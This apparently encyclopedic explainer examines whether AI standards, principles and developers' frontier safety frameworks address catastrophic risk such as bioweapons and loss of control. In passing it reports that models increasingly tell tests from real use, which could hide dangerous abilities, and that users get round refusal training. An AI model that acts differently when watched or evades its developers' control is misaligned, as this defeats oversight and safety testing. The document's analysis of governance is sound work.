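# Whether AI standards and governance bodies address catastrophic risk from advanced AI

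## The bodies, the risks and what counts as addressing them

Since the mid-2010s, companies, governments, professional societies and civil-society groups have founded bodies to write standards, guidance and codes of practice for artificial intelligence (AI). Most of their documents are voluntary, and they range from rules on data quality to methods for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Researchers and officials disagree about whether this work addresses catastrophic risk from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, or deals mainly with harms that deployed systems already cause, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "address", which can mean anything from naming a risk in a document to forbidding the release of a product.

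### Four kinds of body

The bodies differ mainly in who may join and who approves the text.

- Broad coalitions bring companies together with charities, universities and media organisations to agree on guidance; the Partnership on AI, a US non-profit, is one.
- Formal standards organisations write technical standards by a fixed consensus procedure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint AI committee with 48 participating members, by the count in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a survey from the UN's telecommunications agency.
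- In government-convened processes a public authority calls the participants together and endorses the result, as the European Commission did with its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- Associations of frontier developers, such as the Frontier Model Forum, admit only companies that build the most capable models.

The line between government oversight and industry self-regulation is not sharp. In October 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, treats it as a path towards self-regulation, although it has government backing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted federal oversight for a standards body of their own, but decided to go ahead without it when a draft executive order stalled (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI,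 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

### What a standard is

The ISO/IEC drafting rules (2021) define a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results" for repeated use. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which a user must meet to claim conformity, while "should" marks a recommendation, which a user may ignore and still conform. Requirements must be objectively verifiable, which rules out phrases such as "sufficiently strong".

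The same rules bar any requirement on a product's reliability that no known test could verify in a reasonably short time. This is a problem for frontier AI, because a committee that wanted to cap the chance of losing control over a model would first need an accepted test for that chance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict the risk it poses afterwards. A management-system standard avoids this problem because it sets rules for how an organisation runs a process, not a level of safety for the product. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard of this type, requires an organisation to assign roles, run a risk process and keep improving both.

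### From proposal to publication

Standards organisations' procedures differ in detail but share six broad stages, according to *Standards at a glance*, a guide from the AI Standards Hub, a British information service. The most relevant version here is in the current procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026).

A project begins when a national standards body, a committee or a recognised partner organisation files a proposal. The committee's participating members, which are national bodies, normally have 12 weeks to vote. To pass, the proposal needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, and in a committee as large as the one for AI, at least five supporters must promise to supply experts. A vote against counts only if the member gives a reason.

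The experts then form a working group and write a draft. ISO expects them to act independently, not as delegates of their countries. When the group agrees on a text, the national bodies have eight to 16 weeks to comment on it. The committee must respond to every comment, and it may circulate further drafts until its chair judges that there is consensus.

Consensus here means general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached by a process that tries to take every party's views into account. It does not require unanimity. Opponents have a right to be heard and may appeal, but they have no veto, and the committee's leadership alone decides whether their opposition is the kind that prevents consensus.

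All national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on what ISO and IEC call the enquiry draft. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee makes technical changes after this vote, it usually puts a final draft to a six-week vote with the same thresholds. ISO and IEC publish the standard within six weeks of approval.

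The votes and the comment period take 38 weeks at their default lengths, not counting drafting. The central office cancels a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, though a committee can obtain one extension of up to a year. ITU put the usual time from proposal to publication at 18 to 36 months. Quicker routes include the Technical Specification, which a committee may publish on a subject still under development. It skips the enquiry vote but may still contain requirements.

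Companies have no vote in this procedure. They take part through experts whom the national bodies nominate, so their influence is greatest during drafting. A little over a quarter of the votes can block a text, which gives drafters who want it to pass some reason to prefer general wording to a numerical limit. Coalitions and developers' associations have no such common rules and can publish as soon as their members agree.

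### How a voluntary document gains force

ISO and IEC state in their drafting rules that a standard does not by itself oblige anyone to follow it, but that a law or contract can create that obligation by referring to the standard.

The European Union has the most developed form of citation in law. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and that the EU's Official Journal then cites in support of a particular law. A product that meets the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means the law presumes that it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the product must show that it falls short. Under *Article 40* of the EU AI Act, the presumption applies to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems,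 but only as far as the standard covers the obligation. A standard that doesn't cover loss of control would give a developer no presumption on that point. Codes of practice do not carry the presumption.

Contracts are a less visible way to enforce standards. A buyer can make conformity a condition of purchase, and the supplier then has to comply or lose the sale. In *AI governance and standards* (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce urged governments to build existing standards into their procurement, partly because small firms that never attend a standards committee will follow what their customers ask for.

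In certification, an outside auditor compares an organisation's practice with a standard before issuing a certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 sets the competence requirements for auditors of AI management systems. The meaning of a certificate depends on the standard used. A management system certificate shows only that the organisation runs the required process, so a certified developer could still release a dangerous model.

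Courts can give weight even to a standard's non-binding passages. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in *KANBrief 2/15*, a newsletter on occupational safety standards, warned that a judge hearing a claim may conclude that a company knew these passages and ought to have followed them. A "should" is therefore weaker than a "shall" but can still have legal effect, though a company learns how much only after something has gone wrong.

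### Catastrophic risk and present harms

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large and possibly irreversible harm. Developers use similar words in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. One framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines a catastrophic outcome as one with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects.

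Biological weapons are the first of two standard cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It adds that it is still hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials prevents people from making them.

The other case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The same report judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to cause this. That judgement is now a year old, and the report also found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability from testers.

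Legislators have needed a more exact definition. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law on frontier developers, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The threshold of 50 people is low compared with the engineered pandemics that many researchers have in mind, but a court can apply it.

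Present harms are those that deployed systems already cause. For example, a recruitment system that learned from a firm's mostly male past hires may mark down women's applications, harming applicants one at a time and often without their knowledge. People also use image generators to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this practice as well documented, but notes that systematic data on its extent are scarce. The report leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier. Such division of labour is common, so a risk's absence from a document does not necessarily mean that it was considered unimportant.

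Some risks belong to both classes, most clearly cyberattacks. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, of which four succeeded, including two on critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Those attacks are a present harm, but an attack by the same means that shut down a region's hospitals or power supply for a week could pass California's threshold. Criminals already use AI for extortion and fraud, and California counts extortion and theft as catastrophic when a model commits them unsupervised and the losses are large enough. Manipulation of opinion and failures of AI agents in critical services can also range from everyday to disastrous. A cybersecurity standard may therefore reduce catastrophic risk even if a search for the word "catastrophic" would miss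 it.

### Five questions to put to a document

Since "address" is so elastic, it helps to break it into parts and ask the same five things of every document:

1. Does it name the risk?
2. Does it give a way of assessing the risk?
3. Does it set a requirement or a threshold?
4. Does it provide for a check by someone outside the organisation?
5. Does it attach a consequence to failure?

Consider an invented clause of a familiar type:

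> The organisation should consider the potential for severe harm to society, including loss of human control over the AI system, when it plans its treatment of risks.

The clause names a catastrophic risk, so the answer to question 1 is yes. It offers no method for finding out how likely loss of control is, or what evidence would bear on it. Because the clause says "should", it is only a recommendation, and a developer could skip it and still claim to conform. An auditor therefore has no requirement to check, and there is no consequence for ignoring the clause. It scores one out of five, though someone summarizing the standard could truthfully write that it "includes loss of control".

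Changing "should" to "shall" would make the clause a requirement, but a developer could still comply by holding a brief discussion and recording it. The clause would also need to require the developer to test the model by a stated method before release, and to prohibit release if the model scores above a stated level. Such a limit is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

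Even for this stronger clause, the answer is yes to only the first three questions. ISO and IEC forbid their committees to write contractual or legal requirements into a standard, so penalties have to come from a law, a contract or a certification scheme. Because it would be unfair to mark a standard down for omitting what its committee isn't allowed to include, questions 4 and 5 are better applied to the standard together with whatever law, contract or scheme enforces it. A document can also get five positive answers and still be inadequate, since the committee may have chosen a poor test or set the limit too high.

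### Where the four views part

Critics say these bodies attend to present harms and neglect catastrophic risk. Defenders of the existing standards reply that general risk-management procedures already cover catastrophic risk, because an organisation that follows them must look for every kind of serious risk. Others argue that present harms should come first, because they are certain and people are suffering them now. Still others think consensus bodies are unsuited to frontier AI, whichever risks they address.

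Anyone can check what the texts cover by reading them, but it is harder to judge whether a general risk management procedure is enough to address catastrophic risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the stages that most such procedures share: planning, then identifying, analysing, evaluating and mitigating risks. None of these stages excludes catastrophic risks. However, the paper also finds that the application of these methods to frontier AI "remains comparatively limited", which could mean either that a sound method is being adopted slowly or that the method lacks something.

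The views also differ on who writes the texts. ITU reports that civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time for committee work. For those who put present harms first, this means that the people most exposed to those harms are missing from the committees. Those who distrust consensus bodies worry more that the committees include the large developers whose conduct the standards would govern. Both the critics' and the defenders' arguments also depend on whether developers act on what the bodies publish. The critics' complaint matters much less if developers would have ignored a stronger text anyway, and the defenders need evidence that companies which adopt a general procedure use it to look for catastrophic risks.

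## The view that they attend to present harms and neglect catastrophic risk

The main proponents of this view are researchers who work on the safety of advanced AI. They have few objections to the standards that committees have already written on bias, privacy and transparency. But they worry that when a government decides to regulate frontier AI and turns to existing standards for the technical content, it will find plenty on those subjects and very little on biological weapons or loss of control.

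### How a gap in standards becomes a gap in law

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung set out the reasoning at length in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many of these researchers publish. They wrote it while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was developing its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. The post is about transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

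In the United States, as they describe it, safety rules often start in informal networks of industry experts, who try out practices and gradually agree on the best ones. Private standards organisations turn some of these practices into standards. If legislators later regulate the technology, they can write the standards into law by reference. Bodies such as ISO try to align the standards across countries. A practice that drops out early is unlikely to reappear later. Even legislators willing to require tests for catastrophic risk may overlook them, because nobody has written the tests in a form that a law can use.

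The three authors suspected that too few committee members had transformative AI in mind, though they gave no membership figures, and they urged safety researchers to join. They conceded that the shortage "might not be a problem today", since it would start to matter only as regulators came to rely on the standards. But they argued that building a standards body with the right people and procedures takes several years, so waiting until researchers had found a solution worth standardising would be too late.

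Peter Cihon had reached a similar conclusion in *Standards for AI Governance*, a 2019 report for the research centre GovAI. He found that international work was concentrating on "standards to improve market efficiency and address ethical concerns". Market-efficiency standards include shared vocabularies and formats that let one firm's product work with another's, and ethical standards cover issues such as bias. Cihon thought these standards might not be enough to create a culture of responsible deployment or to bring safety specifications into fundamental research.

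Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, repeated that finding five years later, but she took it from Cihon, so her paper is not independent evidence for it. She also described the standards that existed by 2024. Committees had worked mainly on terminology and on AI in general rather than frontier systems, though they had recently begun to write standards on managing risk. Standards for measuring and testing models, the kind that could contain a capability threshold, still needed much more work.

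Her account of the ISO/IEC AI committee suggests a reason. The committee responds to market need, as its members express it in the proposals they approve, rather than choosing its own agenda. A firm that sells recruitment software can use a standard on bias because its customers ask about bias. It is harder to think of a customer who would ask a supplier to prove that a model cannot escape human control. A procedure like this can produce very little work on catastrophic risk even if nobody on the committee opposes such work.

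The same facts may have another explanation. Fort judges each type of standard partly by its maturity, meaning whether the science is good enough to standardise. If committee members have no accepted test for loss of control, they may leave it out because they have nothing sound to write, even if they worry about it. The charge of neglect is stronger where the science is not the obstacle. Fort's candidates for frontier standards include scrutiny by outside experts, deployment protocols, and monitoring for new information about a model's capabilities. A committee could write at least a basic rule on each of these without waiting for a research breakthrough.

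Some people who accept the diagnosis do not want the existing committees to fill the gap. Fort compares three groups of countries that might write the missing standards, with a leading role for AI safety institutes, government bodies whose technical staff study and test models. She would have the signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, ten countries and the European Union, set safety thresholds for frontier models. A group including the United States and China could agree on plans for responding to incidents. She rates the much broader membership of the ISO/IEC committee high on legitimacy but low on expertise and speed of response. She thinks it is better suited to work such as shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

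O'Keefe and colleagues also raised the possibility of a new organisation devoted to transformative AI. In a reply under their post, a commenter, evidently Cihon, supported the idea but cautioned that standards mostly spread good practice from the leading firms to everyone else and can't easily influence the leaders. If that is right, safety researchers could join every relevant committee and still have little effect on the few developers whose models create the risk.

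### What counts of AI principles found

Cihon, Fort and O'Keefe's group described a field they knew, but they did not count the contents of any documents. Several other researchers counted the contents of ethical principles, which are shorter and looser documents than technical standards.

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena published *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* in 2019. They searched for documents that set out ethical principles for AI and found 84, from companies, governments and other organisations. They coded the texts by hand, drawing the categories from the texts themselves, and ended with 11 principles. No principle appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, followed by justice and fairness.

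Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published *Principled Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. They chose 36 prominent documents, including the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, and sorted 47 principles into eight themes. Because they chose prominent documents, the percentages they report describe the best-known texts rather than the whole field.

| Theme | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Fjeld and colleagues (36 documents) |
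|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% |
| Avoiding harm, or safety and security | 71% | 81% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |
| Human control of technology | no separate category | 69% |
| Long-term effects | no separate category | 33% |

The last row is the closest that either count comes to catastrophic risk, but it is only loosely related. Fjeld's team used it for the principle that designers should consider the long-term effects of their technology. A document could qualify by mentioning slow changes in society, so probably fewer than the 12 documents behind the 33% were meant to cover catastrophes. The figure for human control is also easy to misread, because that theme included a person's right to have a human review an automated decision, such as a loan refusal. That right is different from the ability to stop a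 system that resists correction.

Jobin's team had no category for long-term or catastrophic risk. Such risks would have fallen under "non-maleficence", their term for avoiding harm, and they reported that harm in the documents mostly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury.

Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, also from 2020, compared 22 guidelines by recording which topics each one discussed. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in about 80% of them. The comparison had no row for catastrophic or existential risk, and the closest one covered dual use, military applications and an AI arms race. Hagendorff's explanation for the three popular topics is that engineers already have, or can imagine, technical fixes for them. If that is right, the pattern critics describe partly reflects what people know how to do, which agrees with Fort's point about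 maturity.

All three counts support the critics' description of the period, when a typical set of principles was about treating people fairly and explaining decisions to them. The best-known exception is the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. They call for planning for and mitigating catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact.

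Those documents predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the first frontier safety frameworks, which developers published in 2023. They addressed systems that ranked job applicants, recognised faces and recommended videos. Principles for such systems would naturally include little about biological weapons, and the counts cannot show whether the same organisations would leave the subject out today. The differences between the columns are another reason for caution. Privacy appears in 56% of one sample and 97% of the other. The two studies were published within months of each other, so the gap must come largely from the choice of documents and the coding.

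### Later counts, with finer categories

Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues extended the method to 200 documents in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023). Transparency, reliability and safety, and fairness were again the most common principles. A larger sample does not solve the problem of broad categories, because "safety" covers both a chatbot that gives wrong answers and one that helps make a pathogen.

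The AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT released in 2024, has categories narrow enough to separate present harms from catastrophic risks. The team collected 777 risks from 43 existing frameworks and sorted them into seven domains and 23 subdomains. Separate subdomains cover discrimination, privacy, AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The average framework covered 34% of the subdomains, and the most complete covered about 70%.

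These figures weaken a simple version of the critics' view. If the average framework omits two-thirds of the subdomains, the absence of catastrophic risk from a given text is weak evidence of a particular bias against it. The frameworks in the repository are also mostly researchers' attempts to classify risks, so they are a poor sample of what standards committees produce. The MIT group has since begun using language models to sort governance documents into its categories. The documents come from AGORA, a Georgetown University collection largely of American laws and policies, so the results will be more informative about legislators than about ISO or the IEEE.

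A better test of the critics' claim would include only standards and guidance for developers of general-purpose models, and would count requirements separately from mentions. Pandemics are irrelevant to a standard on bias in recruitment software, so including that standard in the total makes the neglect of catastrophic risk look worse than it is. Conversely, a sample of documents like the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which focuses on frontier AI, would suggest that present harms were neglected instead.

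### The Dumfries House Principles

A text published on 4 December 2026 shows how far the subject matter has moved since those early counts. King Charles III had invited leading figures in AI to Dumfries House in Scotland that September and urged them to keep the technology under human control, according to Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks on international affairs, then worked out the text with the participants in confidence. Some participants worked for leading AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or for other large technology firms, such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Others came from government, universities and civil society.

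Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), an explainer from a news site, lists the headings of the ten principles. One heading, "Prudence at the frontier is common sense," is directly about the most advanced systems.

Other principles could bear on catastrophic risk, depending on how one reads them. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) describes the principle on power as aimed at preventing any person, company or country from gaining unchecked power through AI. Some researchers regard an AI-assisted seizure of power as a catastrophe in its own right. Another principle asks for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, which is broad enough to include almost any danger.

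The principle "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate" is the hardest to classify. In Faisal's account, it reserves for humans the decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom. Most of these are decisions about one person at a time, which courts, hospitals and police forces already make. So although the principle sounds like it is about loss of control, it is closer to the "human control" theme of the 2020 count than to the fear that a system might evade its developers.

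The other six headings deal with AI as a source of progress, service to people and the environment, the physical world, fair sharing of benefits and burdens, work, and education. None of them mentions privacy or discrimination either. Most of the text around the frontier principle is about how to spread the gains from AI rather than about present harms, so it differs from the critics' account in a way they did not predict.

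The Dumfries text names catastrophic risk. It requires developers to address the technology's unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press report. A researcher repeating the early counts would therefore have to choose between counting documents and counting headings, either of which would give a correct figure. In a sample of such texts, the share of documents that name the risk would be near 100%, while the share of headings would look small, because one principle in ten is plainly about frontier AI.

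Neither number would show what a developer has to do. The text passes the first of the five questions by naming the risk, but it seems to fail the rest, at least for catastrophic risk. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents the principles as values and limits that people can use to judge their choices, and says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. It mentions no method for assessing a frontier model and no level of capability at which a developer should stop. Thesis9 points out that no outside body checks whether companies comply, and that there are no penalties if they don't.

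It is unclear who has agreed to the principles. Thesis9 writes that AI companies have signed the text, while Faisal reports that it has no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation mentions only participants who contributed. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, welcomed the principles, which is a weaker endorsement than signing them, and said that developers must ensure "that safety sets the pace of progress".

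Campaigners and regulators can still quote public statements like this when a company's conduct falls short. Thesis9 offers two examples of conduct that would be easy to expose: building a system that removes any route of appeal to a human, and targeting children with manipulative design. Both are present harms, and on both subjects the principles come with "practical implications" that an outsider can compare with a product. It would be much harder to show that a company had been imprudent at the frontier, because a developer that releases a risky model can describe almost any amount of testing as prudence.

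Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also welcomed the principles. But according to Thesis9, he told the BBC that recent cyberattacks and warnings about AI's threat to encryption showed that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decided what happens. His complaint is about who has the authority to decide, so mentioning existential risk more often in the principles would not address it.

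### Attention and protection

The main reply to the critics follows from this example. A count of themes measures attention, not protection. There can be less protection than the count suggests, because naming a risk takes a company almost no effort, or more, because some rules, such as those on cybersecurity, reduce catastrophic risk without mentioning it. Defenders of general risk-management standards go further and claim that a sound procedure covers risks that the standard never mentions.

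The critics have a reasonable answer to at least part of this. Someone has to notice a risk before anyone can write a test for it, and a committee that never discusses loss of control will not set a threshold for it. If almost no document in a field mentions a risk, specific requirements for it are probably missing too, whereas a high count does not show whether such requirements exist.

O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that an ideal standards body would have a duty to communicate how much each standard, properly applied, reduces worst-case risk. An honest estimate would be very uncertain for loss of control, where the tests are in doubt, but it would let readers compare how much protection two standards offer, which they cannot do by counting the themes each one mentions. O'Keefe and colleagues also wanted rules for whole organisations, so that a developer could not infer that a model was safe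 merely because it had met a list of technical requirements.

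## The view that general risk-management standards already cover catastrophic risk

Defenders of the existing standards argue that they are general enough to cover catastrophic risk. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, is a guideline for managing "any type of risk" in any industry. A hospital that follows it will look for outbreaks of infection as well as wet floors, although the text mentions neither. In the same way, an AI developer that identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats all its risks will have to deal with biological weapons and loss of control, even if nobody on the ISO committee had them in mind.

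A general procedure also has an advantage over a list of dangers, because developers who follow it can find dangers that nobody had described when the committee wrote the standard. A committee can list only the dangers it has thought of, and ISO takes so long to approve a standard that the list could be out of date when it appeared. If developers need more detail, specialists can write a profile, a document that applies a general standard to one technology and can be revised without a new ISO vote. On this view, the critics have found a shortage of profiles, and the underlying standards are sound.

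### What the three standards ask for

ISO 31000 is guidance, and ISO rules out certifying anyone against it. ISO's vocabulary for the subject, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged, defines the steps of the process. They come in this order:

1. **Scope, context and criteria.** The organisation decides what the process will cover. It also sets its risk criteria, the yardstick by which it will later judge how much a risk matters.
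2. **Identification.** It finds and describes its risks, including their sources, the events that could follow and the possible consequences.
3. **Analysis.** It works out the level of each risk, which combines the consequences with their likelihood. The likelihood can be a number or a word such as "unlikely".
4. **Evaluation.** It compares that level with its criteria and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
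5. **Treatment.** It can give up the activity, remove the source of the risk, make the event less likely or less harmful, share the risk through insurance or a contract, or knowingly keep the risk.

Throughout, the organisation consults the people its decisions affect, monitors its risks and keeps records.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), or ISO/IEC 23894, adapts this process to AI. It follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds advice where AI differs. It recommends that developers track how people use their systems after release, watch for previously unknown risks, and allow for a new technology's short track record. It also recommends that they consider how their systems affect fairness, privacy, employment, safety and human rights. This standard is also guidance, so companies can ignore any of it.

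ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the three that an auditor can certify a company against. The company's process for assessing AI risks must give consistent, comparable results and consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the company. The company then chooses how to treat the risks, compares its choices with a list of controls in an annex, and justifies any control it leaves out. Management must approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. The standard also requires internal audits, regular management reviews, and a separate assessment of each system's impact on people and society.

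Another annex suggests objectives and sources of risk for a company to consider. In Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), the Australian edition, the headings for objectives include safety, security, robustness and privacy. The headings for sources of risk include a system's level of automation, faulty hardware and a lack of transparency. A developer could discuss loss of control under "level of automation", but there is no heading for catastrophic harm or dangerous capabilities.

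Outsiders can check whether a company complies with ISO/IEC 42001, and a company that fails the audit can lose its certificate. But like other management-system standards, it sets no limit on the product. It contains no capability threshold and no test for whether a model could help make a weapon.

### A profile for general-purpose models

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is the best attempt to supply the missing detail. Most of its authors are at the University of California, Berkeley, and it is mainly for developers of the largest models. It builds on ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Several of the steps it marks as the minimum for any user bear directly on catastrophic risk.

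One step in the profile is to set thresholds for risks the developer will not tolerate. The profile quotes NIST's advice that if catastrophic risks are "present", a developer should safely stop developing the system, and stop any use of it, until those risks are under control. Another step is to review all the high-priority steps before each major decision to proceed. These decisions include large investments in development, so a developer would have to consider the risks before paying to train a bigger model and again before releasing it.

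Barrett and colleagues also ask developers to find out whether a model could have catastrophic impacts. The things to look for include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the ability to deceive people in harmful ways, and loss of understanding and control of a system in the real world. They also include correlated failures, in which many products built on the same model fail in the same way. Barrett and colleagues say developers should use red teams, testers who attack a model to expose its weaknesses, and keep track of important risks even when nobody can yet measure them.

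The profile is good evidence that the general process can accommodate catastrophic risk, since all of these steps fit inside it. But it is weaker evidence that the standards already cover the subject, because eight researchers had to write the specific content, and a company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without having read the profile. The profile also tells each developer to set its own threshold, which is the most important number. Even NIST's strict wording depends on what counts as catastrophic risk being "present", and a developer could argue that a small enough chance doesn't qualify.

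### How developers' own frameworks compare

A developer writing a frontier safety framework starts by naming a few kinds of catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and then sets a capability threshold for each. If tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, the developer applies the safeguards the framework specifies for that threshold or withholds the model.

Companies fill in this outline differently. Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and gave each level its own safeguards. Meta linked its thresholds directly to decisions about whether to stop development, withhold a model, or release it. Microsoft looked first for early signs of a dangerous ability and ran deeper tests only if it found them.

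*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led paper, compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards from other industries. It found that the company frameworks included things the standards lacked, and vice versa.

| Step | Stronger in the standards | Stronger in the frameworks |
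|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Enough resources for the work; separate roles for managing risk and overseeing it | Channels for reporting incidents; testing by outsiders |
| Criteria | Reasons for the criteria; a clear link to likelihood and consequences | Capability thresholds for particular dangers |
| Identification | A broad search that allows for gaps in knowledge | A short list of catastrophic risks that the developer must assess |
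| Analysis | Several techniques together; an estimate of the level of risk | Tests of models, with early signs that trigger deeper tests |
| Evaluation | A fresh look at the risk after safeguards; written records | Decisions that follow from the results, such as stopping development |
| Treatment | Reasons for each safeguard and a plan for applying it | Safeguards made for AI, such as filters against misuse and staged release |

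The table describes tendencies, with exceptions such as Microsoft's framework, which compared risks before and after safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues worked from published documents, and they acknowledge that companies may do more internally than they disclose.

Their findings partly support the defenders' complaint about lists. OpenAI's framework covered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. A developer that applied the "measurable" condition strictly could leave out loss of control because nobody has a good test for it. Barrett and colleagues' instruction to track risks that cannot yet be measured is the better rule here, and it comes from general risk management.

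Yet the comparison does not support the claim that general standards are enough. It describes them as often abstract, slow to change and not designed with frontier AI in mind, and it recommends combining the two approaches.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which shares several authors with the comparison, is more pessimistic about how easily the approaches fit together. It sorts problems by whether experts lack scientific agreement, frontier AI conflicts with established risk management, or people fail to apply methods they agree on. Of the 30 problems it lists from planning to evaluation, at least 13 are conflicts with established methods and at least ten are failures to apply agreed ones. The list is not exhaustive, so the exact proportions mean little, but the number of conflicts is evidence against the view that developers only need to start applying methods that already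 work.

The clashes begin at the planning stage, where safety standards depend on knowing what a product is for. People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, and a customer who retrains one also becomes a kind of producer. At the analysis stage, developers rely on tests of what a model can do. These tests don't measure risk, which also depends on who has access to the model and what they want to do with it. There is little evidence about how well many safeguards work in real use. A developer that has assessed each risk separately has no agreed way to combine them, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model.

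The choice of baseline is another difficulty. Many developers consider only marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what is already available, and some measure it against their own previous model or a competitor's. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model is 20% more dangerous than the last. After ten models, the danger would be about six times its original level, even if developers considered each increase small.

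### One dangerous model under both approaches

Suppose a developer's early tests suggest that its new model might help someone with no scientific training cause mass casualties with a biological agent. The figures below are invented.

Under the ISO process, the developer first has to include this misuse in the scope of its assessment, even though it intended the model as an ordinary assistant. It then describes the risk's source as the model's knowledge of biology, the event as a successful attack by a novice who could not have managed it alone, and the consequence as a very large number of deaths.

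Analysis is much harder. The developer might estimate that 20 people a year will seriously attempt an attack, and that the model adds 1 in 10,000 to each person's chance of success. Together these give an added risk of about 1 in 500 a year. An experiment with volunteers on harmless tasks could provide some evidence of how much the model helps a novice. The number of people who will try is closer to a guess, and doubling it doubles the estimated risk.

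The developer compares 1 in 500 with its criteria and, if the risk is too high, moves to treatment. Safety standards rank safeguards by reliability, with safe design first, then protective devices, then instructions to users. For a model, the closest equivalent of safe design is removing dangerous material from the training data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites early evidence that this works better for complex scientific knowledge than for simple tendencies such as rudeness, which is encouraging for biological risks. Protective devices include training the model to refuse requests, but users can often get around them. One public competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on commercial models. After treatment, the developer estimates the remaining risk and compares it with the criteria again.

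A developer using a frontier safety framework would need far fewer estimates to reach a decision, and would not have to estimate the number of attackers. The framework already lists biological weapons, and its threshold might be the ability to give a novice significant help. The developer runs quick tests, then more thorough ones, and perhaps asks outside experts to test the model too. If the developer cannot show that the model is below the threshold, it adds the safeguards set out in the framework or withholds release.

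That makes the framework more likely to produce action in time. Its weakness is that the developer cannot tell whether the remaining risk is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5 million, or whether its threshold for biology is as cautious as its threshold for cyberattacks. The ISO process requires developers to estimate the level of risk, but they can satisfy it with poor guesses. Ideally, developers would use the test results to estimate likelihood, but they still have little guidance on how to do this.

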